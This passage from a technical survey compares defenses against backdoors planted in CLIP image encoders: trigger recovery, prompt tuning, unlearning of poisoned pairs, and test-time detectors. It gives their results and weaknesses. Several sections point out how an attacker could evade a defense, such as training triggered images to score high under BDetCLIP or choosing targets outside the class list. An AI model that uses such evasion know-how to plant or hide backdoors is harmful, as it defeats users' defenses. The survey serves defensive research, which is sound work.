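L_{\text{align}}&=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x'),g(t^*))/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x'),g(t_k))/\tau)}\\
L_{\text{emb}}&=\left\lVert\frac{f(x')}{\lVert f(x')\rVert}-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\right\rVert_2\\
L_{\text{sim}}&=1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x',x)\\
L_{\text{mask}}&=\lVert m\rVert_1
\end{aligned}
$$

The alignment loss moves the altered image toward the target's text and away from the other classes. The embedding loss counteracts this by keeping the image's embedding close to the original's. The visual similarity loss keeps the altered image looking much like the original, and the sparsity loss keeps the mask small. Sun and colleagues set the four weights to 5, 0.5, 1 and 0.01.

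The recovered patterns worked on 76% to 91% of images, four to nine percentage points less than the real triggers. For patch attacks, the pattern appeared in the corner where the attacker had put the patch. A mask and a pattern can't reproduce WaNet's distortion exactly, but the search found an irregular pattern that worked on 91% of images. The repair only needs a pattern that activates the backdoor, not an exact copy of the trigger.

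The loss weights need to be chosen with some care. When Sun and colleagues raised the weight of the sparsity loss from 0.01 to 0.05, the recovered pattern's success fell from 90% to 20% for the blended trigger and from 76% to 12% for SIG. Both triggers cover the whole image, so strongly favoring small masks prevents the method from recovering anything like them. The paper describes the method as not very sensitive to its weights, which is inconsistent with these results. But the defender, unlike one using CleanCLIP or PAR, can measure how often the recovered pattern works on the suspect model and adjust the weights if it works badly.

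### Tuning the neurons that react to the trigger

Many older defenses for classifiers also look for the neurons responsible for a backdoor, but without a trigger they have to rely on assumptions about which neurons those are. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) gives the examples of one method that looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean images and another that looks for neurons sensitive to adversarial noise. InverTune can instead compare the network's activity with and without the recovered trigger.

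InverTune first measures how much the trigger changes each layer's average activations, relative to their size on clean images. It selects the layers whose change is more than one standard deviation above the mean. ResNet-50 has four main stages, and under BadCLIP their changes were 0.14, 0.18, 0.14 and 1.38. The threshold was 0.99, so only the last stage qualified. In ViT-B/16, the most affected layers were the fourth to sixth of twelve blocks. Within each selected layer, InverTune uses k-means to split the neurons into two groups by how much the trigger changes them, then tunes only the group that changes more.

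Write $a_i$ for the activation of a chosen neuron and $f_0$ for the image encoder before the repair. The tuning loss is

$$
\sum_i\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)^2+\beta\Big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(t_y))-\mathrm{sim}(f_0(x),g(t_y))\Big)^2 .
$$

The first term makes the chosen neurons respond in the same way whether or not the trigger is present. The second keeps each clean image's similarity to its class text unchanged. With $\beta=0$, CA fell to 0.12%, presumably because the neurons can satisfy the first term by responding in the same way to everything. At $\beta=0.5$, which Sun and colleagues chose, CA was 55.3% and the ASR was 0.5%. At $\beta=1.75$, CA rose to 57.0%, but the ASR also rose, to 10.7%.

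The tuning takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images. The whole procedure takes about two hours on one consumer GPU, and recovering the trigger takes half of that time.

Recovering the trigger was necessary. When Sun and colleagues skipped that step and tuned the neurons against the universal perturbation, BadCLIP still worked on 54% of images. When they used adversarial images aimed at "mushroom" instead, it worked on 33%.

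### InverTune compared with fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues compared InverTune with four repair methods that fine-tune the model without looking for the trigger. All the models are ResNet-50 versions of OpenAI's CLIP. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet, and its last row gives clean accuracy under the BadCLIP attack.

| Attack | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
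|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 87.73% | 33.67% | 4.62% | 3.87% | 6.03% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 64.10% | 52.36% | 11.38% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 55.59% | 36.72% | 9.89% | 22.94% | 0.28% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 58.38% | 24.98% | 10.94% | 4.51% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 19.71% | 5.21% | 0.19% | 2.27% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 86.03% | 75.17% | 21.16% | 17.78% | 0.49% |
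| CA under BadCLIP | 58.32% | 54.16% | 54.18% | 51.74% | 50.95% | 55.25% |

InverTune has the lowest ASR for every attack except BadEncoder, and under BadCLIP it also keeps the most accuracy of any repair.

Sun and colleagues, who developed InverTune, ran this comparison, and some of the other methods do worse in it than elsewhere. CleanCLIP left WaNet with an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%, whereas Xun and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both found that it removed WaNet almost completely. The largest discrepancy is for PAR on ViT-B/32, which left BadCLIP with an ASR of 76% in Sun and colleagues' test but 18% in the PAR paper. The attacked models were different, and Sun and colleagues had changed PAR's learning rates because the original settings did not reproduce its reported performance on their larger dataset. The size of InverTune's lead is therefore uncertain. But the best ASRs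 against BadCLIP in the CleanerCLIP and PAR papers were about 18%, so InverTune's ASR of below 1% is a real improvement if others can reproduce it.

The methods also used different data. The four fine-tuning methods had 500,000 pairs from CC3M, the collection the attacker's data came from, while InverTune had 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set, which covers the same classes as the accuracy test. This overlap could have helped InverTune's accuracy on ImageNet, though it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In caption retrieval on MSCOCO, the BadCLIP model put a correct caption in the top ten for 71.3% of images before repair, 69.6% after InverTune and 68.3% after plain fine-tuning.

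InverTune also reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 1% or less on ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. CA fell more on the vision transformers, by six points on ViT-B/32 and seven on ViT-B/16 (from 66.8% to 59.8%).

### When the target may be hard to find

Sun and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the universal perturbation will be "functionally equivalent" to the trigger. They assume that the trigger moves every image's embedding by about the same vector, that this vector points toward the target's text embedding, and that moving along it is the most efficient way to make an image resemble a text. These assumptions already make the target the easiest wrong class to reach, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem doesn't show why a real backdoor's direction would be more efficient than every other direction.

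The paper's measurements support a weaker claim. In all six attacks, the universal perturbation raised the target's share of predictions more than any other class's, which is enough for the selection rule to work. But the perturbation is not equivalent to the real trigger. WaNet's real trigger worked on 96% of images and BadEncoder's on 80%, while the perturbation raised the target's share by only 26 and 4 points, respectively. Tuning against the perturbation also failed to remove the backdoor.

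If a model has a weak planted backdoor and a stronger natural one, like the birthday-cake pattern that Huang and colleagues found in a public CLIP model, InverTune might select the natural backdoor's target class and repair that backdoor first. InverTune can also miss a planted backdoor that is very weak. With BadCLIP at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, it failed to identify the target, although the ASR was only 1.3% and there was little to repair. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, InverTune reduced the ASR from 65.5% to 0.05%.

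The rule also needs a list of candidate classes. Sun and colleagues use ImageNet's 1,000 classes and argue that a target outside the list will usually be close to a class on it, as mushroom is to agaric. This is plausible for everyday objects but much less so for a person's name, a company's logo, or a single photograph like the targets in Liu and Zhang's attack. An attacker who expects the defender to use ImageNet's classes can also choose a target unlike any of them. The defender can make the list longer, but still has to think of something close to the target. A longer list adds less computation than it would for Neural Cleanse, because InverTune runs one search for the whole list instead of one per class.

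The paper's two adaptive attacks train the backdoor to resist trigger recovery, but they don't exploit this weakness. The stronger one reduced the recovered pattern's success to 63.5%. InverTune still identified the target, and the imperfect pattern was enough to reduce the ASR to 0.01%.

A model can also contain several backdoors. When a model had two, targeting "mushroom" and "lemon", those classes came first and second in the ranking, and one round of repair reduced both ASRs to about 2% or less. One round was enough because the backdoors overlapped. The pattern recovered for "mushroom" also put "lemon" among the top three classes for 78% of images. With four backdoors, three still worked on 21% to 23% of images after the first round. A second round reduced all four ASRs to 2.3% or less, with CA down from 58.4% to 54.8%, but a real defender wouldn't know how many rounds to run.

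Tests on a clean CLIP model suggest that a defender could repeat the repair until the search no longer finds a working pattern. On that model, the class that gained most changed from run to run ("wool" in one, "desktop computer" in another), and the patterns recovered for these classes worked on less than 0.2% of images. Running the full repair on the clean model lowered its accuracy by less than one point, compared with five points for PAR on an untampered model. However, the tests covered only one clean model, and a clean model with a natural backdoor might never reach this stopping point.

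### Finding the false label with a segmentation model

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* proposes EftCLIP, which finds the target in a different way. It passes the labels that a suspect CLIP model assigns to an image to a segmentation model, which tries to locate each labeled object in the image. If CLIP's top label is "umbrella" but the segmentation model can't find an umbrella, the label is suspicious. EftCLIP then fine-tunes the CLIP model as CleanCLIP does, using clean pairs that give extra weight to the affected labels.

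The selection adds little to the repair. On OpenAI's CLIP with a patch trigger, the attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 13.9%, compared with 17.0% for CleanCLIP. The 17.0% figure seems to come from Bansal and colleagues' paper rather than a new run. On a model trained on CC3M, the rate was 9.7%, compared with 10.6% for CleanCLIP.

The detection step also needs triggered images, because a defender with only clean images would have no false "umbrella" labels to find. It flagged 87% to 90% of triggered images, but the researchers had pasted the trigger onto those images themselves. EftCLIP could be useful after someone has collected images from a suspected attack, whereas InverTune can start from clean images alone.

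### Changing only the text prompts

A defender can also repair a zero-shot classifier by changing only the class texts, not the encoders. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) do this with Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), which replaces the words around each class name with four learned vectors, a separate set for each class. In the model they backdoored with BadCLIP, triggered images were classified as the target, but their embeddings lay away from those of real target images, so new text embeddings can move the classifier's boundary between the two groups.

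CBPT needs something to stand in for the trigger during training. It takes a clean image $x$ and guesses that the target is the most similar wrong class, which for a truck might be "bus". From that class it picks the photo $x_{\text{pos}}$ whose embedding is farthest from the original image's. It then adjusts faint noise $\delta$ on the image to minimize

$$
\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{pos}})\big),
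$$

which moves the image away from its original embedding and toward the bus photo. CBPT trains the prompts to give both the clean and the noisy image the right label, with extra penalties when the noisy one looks like a bus or its class probabilities differ from the clean image's.

With 16 labelled ImageNet images per class, CBPT reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 85.2% to 0.39%, while average clean accuracy stayed at 58.9%. BadCLIP's ASR fell from 98.8% to 0.54% with CBPT, compared with 94.4% with CleanCLIP. Kong and colleagues compared CBPT only with CleanCLIP and plain fine-tuning, not with the stronger CleanerCLIP or PAR.

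The reason CBPT works so well is not obvious. It doesn't really recover the trigger, because the noise is different for every image and its guessed target is usually not the attacker's. Kong and colleagues argue that adversarial noise produces features like a trigger's because it exploits the same shortcut. Sun and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, since tuning neurons against adversarial images left BadCLIP working a third of the time. Part of CBPT's effect may come from replacing the texts that the attacker linked to the trigger. But the noise also matters, since BadCLIP's ASR after the repair was 24.7% when Kong and colleagues chose the closest photo of the guessed class instead of the farthest.

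CBPT doesn't change the encoders, so the image encoder still contains the backdoor. The new prompts don't protect anyone who uses that encoder for a linear probe, for image search with ordinary text, or in a large vision-language model. Adding a class to the classifier requires labelled images and a new prompt. CBPT therefore suits someone who needs one classifier with a fixed list of classes.

Changing the prompts makes more sense when the attacker put the backdoor in them. After CLIP-Inspector reconstructed a trigger for a prompt-tuned model, Jindal and colleagues added it to clean images and retrained the prompt-tuning part of the model to give the correct labels. This reduced ASR to below 10%.

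### Unlearning the poisoned pairs

A defender who has the suspect training data can use the attacker's own samples for the repair. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Threats*, imagine a training platform that can inspect both a customer's data and the finished model. Their method, UBT, also needs a trusted CLIP model. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, describe the steps in more detail:

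1. Use the trusted model to find the 1% of image-caption pairs that match worst.
2. Train a copy of the backdoored model to raise the similarity of these pairs toward 1, with the normal CLIP loss on the rest. The copy fits the poisoned pairs more easily because they share a trigger.
3. Keep the suspicious pairs that now have the highest similarity. With 500,000 training pairs, this leaves about 71.
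4. Combine each of the 71 images with each of the 71 captions, which gives about 5,000 pairs. Add versions in which the captions contain only the tokens that contribute most to the match, such as "banana" in "a photo of a banana".
5. Train the original backdoored model to lower the similarity of all these pairs.

The second step separates poisoned pairs from harmless mismatches. In one test with a patch trigger, the average similarity was 0.94 for poisoned pairs and 0.76 for clean ones.

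Liang and colleagues restrict some captions to a few tokens so that the model forgets the link to the target without losing other knowledge. They call this local token unlearning. Their results on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model, given here as ASRs, suggest that it contributes little:

| Attack | No defense | CleanCLIP | Unlearning with whole captions | UBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 80.9% | 14.6% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
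| Blended | 98.0% | 2.2% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| SIG | 90.9% | 48.5% | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| SSBA | 66.2% | 15.5% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Clean accuracy was also nearly the same with and without token selection, and at most about two points below the undefended model's. The longer paper gives 4.3% for SSBA even with token selection, which removes the only sizeable difference. Almost all the benefit comes from finding the right pairs. When Liu and colleagues used Anti-Backdoor Learning to choose the pairs instead, the patch's ASR rose to 90% and clean accuracy fell by 11 points.

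UBT therefore depends on the poisoned pairs being among the worst matches. A clean-label attack would probably go undetected in the first step. The main tests leave out BadCLIP, although Siyuan Liang led the work on both that attack and UBT. If the dataset contained fewer than 71 poisoned pairs, the model would also have to unlearn some correct matches.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, need only examples of the trigger, not the poisoned dataset. They fine-tune the backdoored model on 2,000 triggered images labelled with the target, which strengthens the backdoor, and then move the weights in the opposite direction:

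$$
\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_b-\alpha(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b).
$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights, $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.53 in the extra training, the repair with $\alpha=2$ would set it to 0.44. The repair preserves accuracy only if the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities depend on different directions in weight space.

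This seems to hold for a known trigger. On ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned for ImageNet, the method reduced a patch trigger's ASR from 93.6% to 2.0% and CA from 67.2% to 63.9%. It completely removed blended-noise and WaNet backdoors while reducing accuracy by less than two points. When the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues use a reverse-engineered substitute and report that the model keeps over 90% of its clean accuracy.

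### Which part of the model changes

| Method | What the defender needs | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| InverTune | labelled images and a list of possible targets | selected neurons in the image encoder |
| EftCLIP | images with the trigger and clean pairs | both encoders |
| CBPT | a few labelled images per class | the text prompts |
| UBT | the suspect training data and a trusted CLIP model | both encoders |
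| Weight subtraction | the trigger or a working substitute | the image encoder |

These differences matter if other systems use the repaired encoder. InverTune trains the image encoder to respond to a triggered truck as it does to an ordinary truck, which should also protect a linear probe or a search engine. UBT only lowers the similarity between triggered images and the target's captions. The triggered images might still have embeddings close to one another, away from both the trucks and the bananas, and a linear probe could give them all the same wrong label. Sun and colleagues tested zero-shot classification and caption retrieval, and Liang and colleagues tested only zero-shot classification, so a user with a different application would have to test the repaired encoder on that application, using the recovered trigger.

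## Checking inputs at test time

A user who can't retrain or repair a model can still check each image before trusting the model's output. This may be the only option for someone who queries an encoder through a company's interface and gets back just embeddings. Checking images also has an advantage over scanning because it doesn't require searching for a trigger. An attacker has to put the real trigger into an image to use the backdoor.

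If an image looks suspicious, the defender can reject it or try to recover the answer the model would have given without the trigger. Rejecting is much easier, and most of the methods below do only that.

### Changing the class descriptions

Older detectors for classifiers alter the image and check whether the output stays the same. STRIP blends it with other images, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo corrupts it in various ways. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the image fixed and changes the text CLIP compares it with.

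Their method needs a list of classes and two kinds of text for each, which GPT-4 writes in advance. One is a set of accurate sentences about the class, covering features such as shape, color and behavior. The other is the class name followed by an irrelevant sentence, for example "A photo of a goldfish" and then a remark about sunlight in a busy street. Write $d_y$ for the average embedding of the accurate sentences about class $y$, and $r_y$ for the embedding of the text with the irrelevant sentence. The score of an image $x$ is

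$$
\Omega(x)=\sum_y\Big[\mathrm{sim}(f(x),d_y)-\mathrm{sim}(f(x),r_y)\Big],
$$

and BDetCLIP flags the image if the score is below a threshold. Suppose the only classes are goldfish and truck. An ordinary goldfish photo might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 to the two goldfish texts and 0.12 and 0.13 to the two truck texts, which gives a score of 0.07. The embedding of a triggered photo mostly reflects the trigger, which has no fins or wheels for the accurate sentences to match, so both differences should be close to zero.

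The table gives the AUC in percent on ImageNet for ResNet-50 CLIP models with the target "banana".

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 77.2 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| Blended | 11.1 | 69.2 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| BadCLIP | 79.4 | 66.9 | 44.3 | 69.4 |
| BadCLIP, after repair with CleanCLIP | 73.2 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 90.9 |

BDetCLIP did about as well with other targets, with a ViT-B/32 encoder, and on datasets of food and everyday objects. It was also the fastest of the four, checking 50,000 images in just over three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours.

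BadCLIP is the exception. BDetCLIP detected it poorly until CleanCLIP had partly repaired the model. The repair was nearly useless alone, leaving the ASR at 90%, but it made the triggered images much easier to detect.

The formula suggests why BadCLIP is hard to detect. If $v$ is the image's embedding scaled to length 1, and the text embeddings also have length 1, the score equals $v\cdot w$, where $w=\sum_y(d_y-r_y)$ is the same for every image. BDetCLIP therefore measures how far an embedding points in one fixed direction. Triggered images have similar embeddings, so they get similar scores, and the method works if those scores happen to be low. According to Xun and colleagues, BadCLIP gives triggered images embeddings close to those of real photos of the target, and those photos have ordinary scores. An attacker who can guess the class list could estimate $w$ and train the backdoor so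 that triggered images score high. Niu and colleagues leave attacks designed against their method to future work.

Detection also depends on the wording of the texts. Lengthening the irrelevant sentences from 10 words to 30 lowered the AUC from 88.7% to 64.4% for a blended trigger with the target "ant".

### Hiding more and more of the image

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the encoder and the image, with no class list or other data. The method relies on the rest of the picture having little effect on a backdoored encoder's embedding while the trigger is active. As the defender covers more of a triggered truck photo, the embedding hardly changes until the covering disables the trigger. The embedding then jumps because the encoder responds to what is left of the truck. The embedding of an ordinary photo changes more gradually.

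BackdoorIDS checks an image in four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16-by-16 grid and cover the squares one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are covered.
2. Embed every partly covered copy.
3. Average the cosine distances between the first five embeddings, and multiply by a constant $s$ to get a radius.
4. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points within that radius of one another in crowded regions. Flag the image if they don't all end up in one cluster.

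The following invented example has only ten embeddings per image, each given by its direction in degrees.

| Image | Directions of the embeddings |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Triggered | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 40, 40.5, 41, 41.5, 42 |

With $s=5$, the radius corresponds to an angle of 10 degrees for the clean image and 2.5 degrees for the triggered one. The clean embeddings form a single chain with no gap wider than 2 degrees. The triggered embeddings have a gap of 38 degrees, far wider than their radius, so DBSCAN splits them into two clusters. The small early changes also help expose the triggered image because they make its radius small.

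Huang, Li and colleagues put triggers on 5% of the test images. One of their attacks, DRUPE, trains the encoder so that the embeddings of triggered images have the same overall distribution as those of clean images. The table counts every refused clean image as an error.

| Attack | Triggered images found | Clean images flagged | ASR after the check | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
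| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 4.5% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 6.9% | 57.5%, 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 4.1% | 61.4%, 46.9% |

BackdoorIDS detects BadCLIP's triggers well, but about five of every six images it flagged in the last row were clean. A clean photo can probably also cause a jump when the covering reaches the last visible part of its main object. The DRUPE result is a little better than it looks, since only 49% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it caught. The paper's counts for DRUPE also imply a clean accuracy of about 64% after the check, not 56%.

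A coarser grid looks like a better default. With 8-by-8 squares, BackdoorIDS flagged only 6.7% of clean images in the last row's test and caught 86.4% of the triggered ones. False alarms also depend on the constant $s$, which Huang, Li and colleagues set by hand to 5 for the small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA.

The method also worked on LLaVA after Liu and Zhang's attack on its image encoder. It detected 97% of triggered images but wrongly flagged 24% of clean ones. Each check embeds about 190 copies of the image. On one consumer GPU, this took 0.03 seconds for the small encoders, 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA, which takes almost 10 seconds to answer even without the check. Other test-time defenses, such as CleanSight, are designed specifically for large vision-language models.

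Under strong JPEG compression (a quality setting below 40), BackdoorIDS no longer detected BadCLIP on ViT-B/32. Huang, Li and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to evade BackdoorIDS, such as a backdoor trained to fade gradually as the trigger disappears.

### Finding and painting over the trigger

CLIPGuard also covers parts of the image, but it looks for the region that causes the suspicious behavior and replaces it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, designed it for users who can obtain only embeddings and similarities. It covers each square of a grid in turn, measures how far the embedding moves, and keeps the squares with the largest effect. A segmentation model, SAM, outlines the objects and patches in those squares. For each outlined region $s$, CLIPGuard makes a copy $\hat x_s$ of the image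 in which an inpainting program has filled the region with plausible background, and computes

$$
\mathrm{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\rVert_2+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(x,t)-\mathrm{sim}(\hat x_s,t)\Big],
$$

where $T$ contains the $k$ texts that best match the original image. A region counts as a trigger if its score is above a threshold, and the model then classifies the image with that region painted over. For a patched truck that CLIP labels "banana", removing the patch moves the embedding a long way and lowers the similarity to "banana", so the patch scores high.

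But if CLIP correctly labels an ordinary photo "truck", painting over the truck also moves the embedding and lowers its similarity to "truck". The score alone doesn't distinguish a trigger from an important object, so detection depends on the threshold, and the first threshold has to suit the dataset.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on CLIP ViT-B/16 encoders that they had fine-tuned with 10% poisoned data. On STL-10, it reduced the average ASR over four older attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, but clean accuracy also fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. BadCLIP's ASR fell from 98.2% to 3.3%. CLIPGuard also reduced the success rate of attacks that write misleading words on the image, which fool CLIP without any backdoor, from 95% to 5%.

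The blended trigger's ASR fell to 6%, which is hard to explain because the trigger covers the whole image and should survive the removal of any small region.

The paper's second set of results is less reliable. The tables label the dataset "ImageNet", but it is Imagenette, a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes. The clean accuracy of 58% before any defense is strangely low for such an easy dataset. Several of the comparison figures also match those that Singh and colleagues published for a different encoder, ResNet-50, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For example, both papers report ASRs of 99.8% without a defense, 62.3% with CleanCLIP and 42.4% with PAR, but this paper gives them for a physical trigger and Singh and colleagues give them for a striped patch. It is therefore doubtful that all the methods were tested on the same models, so CLIPGuard's lead is weak evidence that it works better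 than the others.

With an 8-by-8 grid, the defense took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on Imagenette, where it inpaints with an image generator. Segmenting the whole image instead of the suspicious squares took 8 seconds and did not lower the ASR.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

An embedding should contain enough information to draw a rough copy of the image. If a trigger patch gives a picture of a truck the embedding of a banana, the copy will show a banana, and the mismatch exposes the trigger. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to rebuild clean images from the suspect encoder's embeddings and some visible pieces of each image, because the embedding alone gives poor copies. It flags an image if the copy's pixels differ too much from the original's.

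The visible pieces are a weakness because the decoder can learn to rely on them and ignore the embedding. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) varied the trigger size on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs. With a 4-pixel trigger, the copies closely resembled the originals, and DeDe's AUC fell to 82.4% even though the backdoor still worked on 96% of images.

DeDe also does badly on larger images. In Huang, Li and colleagues' tests, it found 89% of BadEncoder's triggered images, which are 32 pixels wide, but 55% of BadCLIP's on ViT-B/32 and only 7% of those in the attack on LLaVA. It flagged 30% of the clean images in the LLaVA test, so it did worse there than random guessing. The researchers had trained the decoder on STL-10, whose images are unlike those in the LLaVA test. The check took only 0.1 seconds per image for CLIP.

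DEFUSE replaces the decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator. Chen, Gui and colleagues fine-tune it on clean ImageNet photos to accept the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of a text prompt. It then draws a new picture from the embedding alone. A correct embedding of a truck may produce a truck seen from another angle, whose pixels match few of the original's, so DEFUSE compares what the two pictures show. Write $G$ for the generator and $\phi$ for DINOv2, a public encoder trained on images alone. The score is

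$$
s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(G(f(x)))\big),
$$

and a low score means that the image probably contains a trigger. This comparison is much more accurate than comparing pixels. The AUC rose from 73.5% to 99.7% for a plain patch attack on CLIP, from 68.9% to 93.1% for BadEncoder, and from 60.5% to 90.2% for CTRL.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE found 76% to 98% of the images with triggers, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged had one. About half the test images seem to have had triggers, which makes the second figure higher than it would be if triggers were rarer. When only 1% of a dataset was poisoned and DEFUSE could remove up to 10% of the dataset, it found 93% of the plain patch samples but only 39% of the BadEncoder samples.

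The generator also worked on kinds of images it hadn't been fine-tuned on, though less consistently. On skin photographs, DEFUSE found 97% of triggered images and flagged 8% of clean ones, but on chest X-rays it found 87% and flagged 17%. The best threshold varies by dataset. Crowded scenes and images with text get low scores even without a trigger, because the generator has no single clear object to reproduce.

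Each check needs at least 20 steps of a large image generator to reach full accuracy, which takes far more computation than a single pass through CLIP. An attacker who knows the whole system can also add faint noise to the image to make the two pictures seem more alike. This reduced the AUC to 78%, but Chen, Gui and colleagues brought it back to 90% by adding random noise before the check. In a separate test, they added as many as 30,000 triggered images to the generator's fine-tuning data, about 3% of the total, and detection hardly changed.

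### Comparing the embedding with those of other encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder directly with other encoders, without the drawing step. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that large models trained separately come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Two such encoders use different coordinates, but they tend to place the same images close together. If one encoder places a photo among the bananas and the others place it among the trucks, someone has probably tampered with the first.

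The defender needs clean images for training and some trusted encoders to serve as references. By default, these are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2. A small transformer takes the suspect embedding $z$ and the reference embeddings $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of the same image and turns them into comparable vectors $h$ and $h_1,\dots,h_K$. Their disagreement is the energy $E$, defined by

$$
-E(z,r_{1:K})=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(h,h_k)+\beta .
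$$

The transformer, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are trained on matched and mismatched sets of embeddings. All the embeddings in a matched set come from one image, while in a mismatched set the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image than the reference embeddings. Training makes $1/(1+e^{E})$ large for matched sets and small for mismatched ones. For instance, if $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=-5$, an average similarity of 0.8 gives an energy of −3 and a value of 0.95, while a similarity of 0.2 gives an energy of 3 and a value of 0.05. The defender flags images with high energy.

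Training requires no triggered images, because a triggered truck image with a banana's embedding looks like a mismatched set. The paper proves that the average energy gap between matched and mismatched sets is at least as large as the mutual information between the suspect and reference embeddings, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof assumes an ideal energy function and mismatched embeddings taken from randomly chosen other images. An attacker who makes one kind of truck look like another would create a smaller mismatch than the proof assumes.

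On ImageNet, the energy had an average AUC of 0.94 over seven attacks on encoders trained on images alone, and 0.95 over two attacks on CLIP. Beatrix, which looks for unusual statistics in a network's features, did better on the image-only encoders, with 0.97, but reached only 0.59 on CLIP. The isolation scores that Huang, Erfani and colleagues designed for filtering CLIP's training data reached 1.00 on CLIP but 0.31 on the image-only encoders. The energy is the only one of the three that worked in both groups, which matters to a user who doesn't know how an attacker planted the backdoor.

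### Refusing an image or recovering the right answer

Detection is enough if the user can refuse an image or send it to a person. A car that has to read a traffic sign can't do that, and a refusal may be enough for an attacker who only wants the car to miss the sign. Such a system needs the correct label, which a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't guarantee. ASR counts only the images that get the attacker's target label, so if the target is "banana" and the model labels a truck with the trigger patch "teapot", the defense is still counted as successful.

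Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore also measure how many triggered images the model classifies correctly. For repair, they train a second network, $D$, to remove noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings with the help of the references. It minimizes

$$
\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\lVert D(z+\sigma\epsilon,\,r_{1:K},\,\sigma)-z\big\rVert_2^2
$$

on clean images, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength and $\lambda(\sigma)$ weights the different strengths. At test time, the network moves the suspect embedding in small steps toward one that fits the references.

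They compared it with three other methods. One repairs images with the decoder from DeDe, a detection method. Another, ZIP, degrades the whole image and has a diffusion model restore it. The third, Decomp, left the ASR near 100% on the image-only encoders and at 81% on CLIP, so the table below omits it. The table gives averages on ImageNet. Without repair, the ASR was about 99%, and the models classified fewer than 1% of triggered images correctly.

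| Encoders | Repair | ASR | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, seven attacks | DeDe's decoder | 33.8% | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| | ZIP | 71.5% | 17.4% | 65.7% |
| | Platonic Defense | 3.4% | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| CLIP, two attacks | DeDe's decoder | 16.4% | 1.2% | 15.6% |
| | ZIP | 51.8% | 10.4% | 42.0% |
| | Platonic Defense | 0.0% | 54.8% | 64.0% |

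DeDe's decoder removes most of the attacker's control but almost never recovers the right class. The embedding of a truck image with the trigger contains little information about the truck, so a decoder that relies on that embedding can't reconstruct the truck well. Clean accuracy is also low, which indicates that the reconstructions are poor even without a trigger.

DEFUSE has a repair mode with a similar problem. It adds noise to the image, has the generator redraw it, and classifies the result. For BadCLIP, this reduced the ASR from 88.9% to 0%, but the model classified only 28.4% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 60% of clean images before the repair. For a plain patch attack, it classified 22% of the triggered images correctly. CLIPGuard is also meant to restore the correct classification, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only its ASR and clean accuracy, so it isn't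 clear how often it succeeds.

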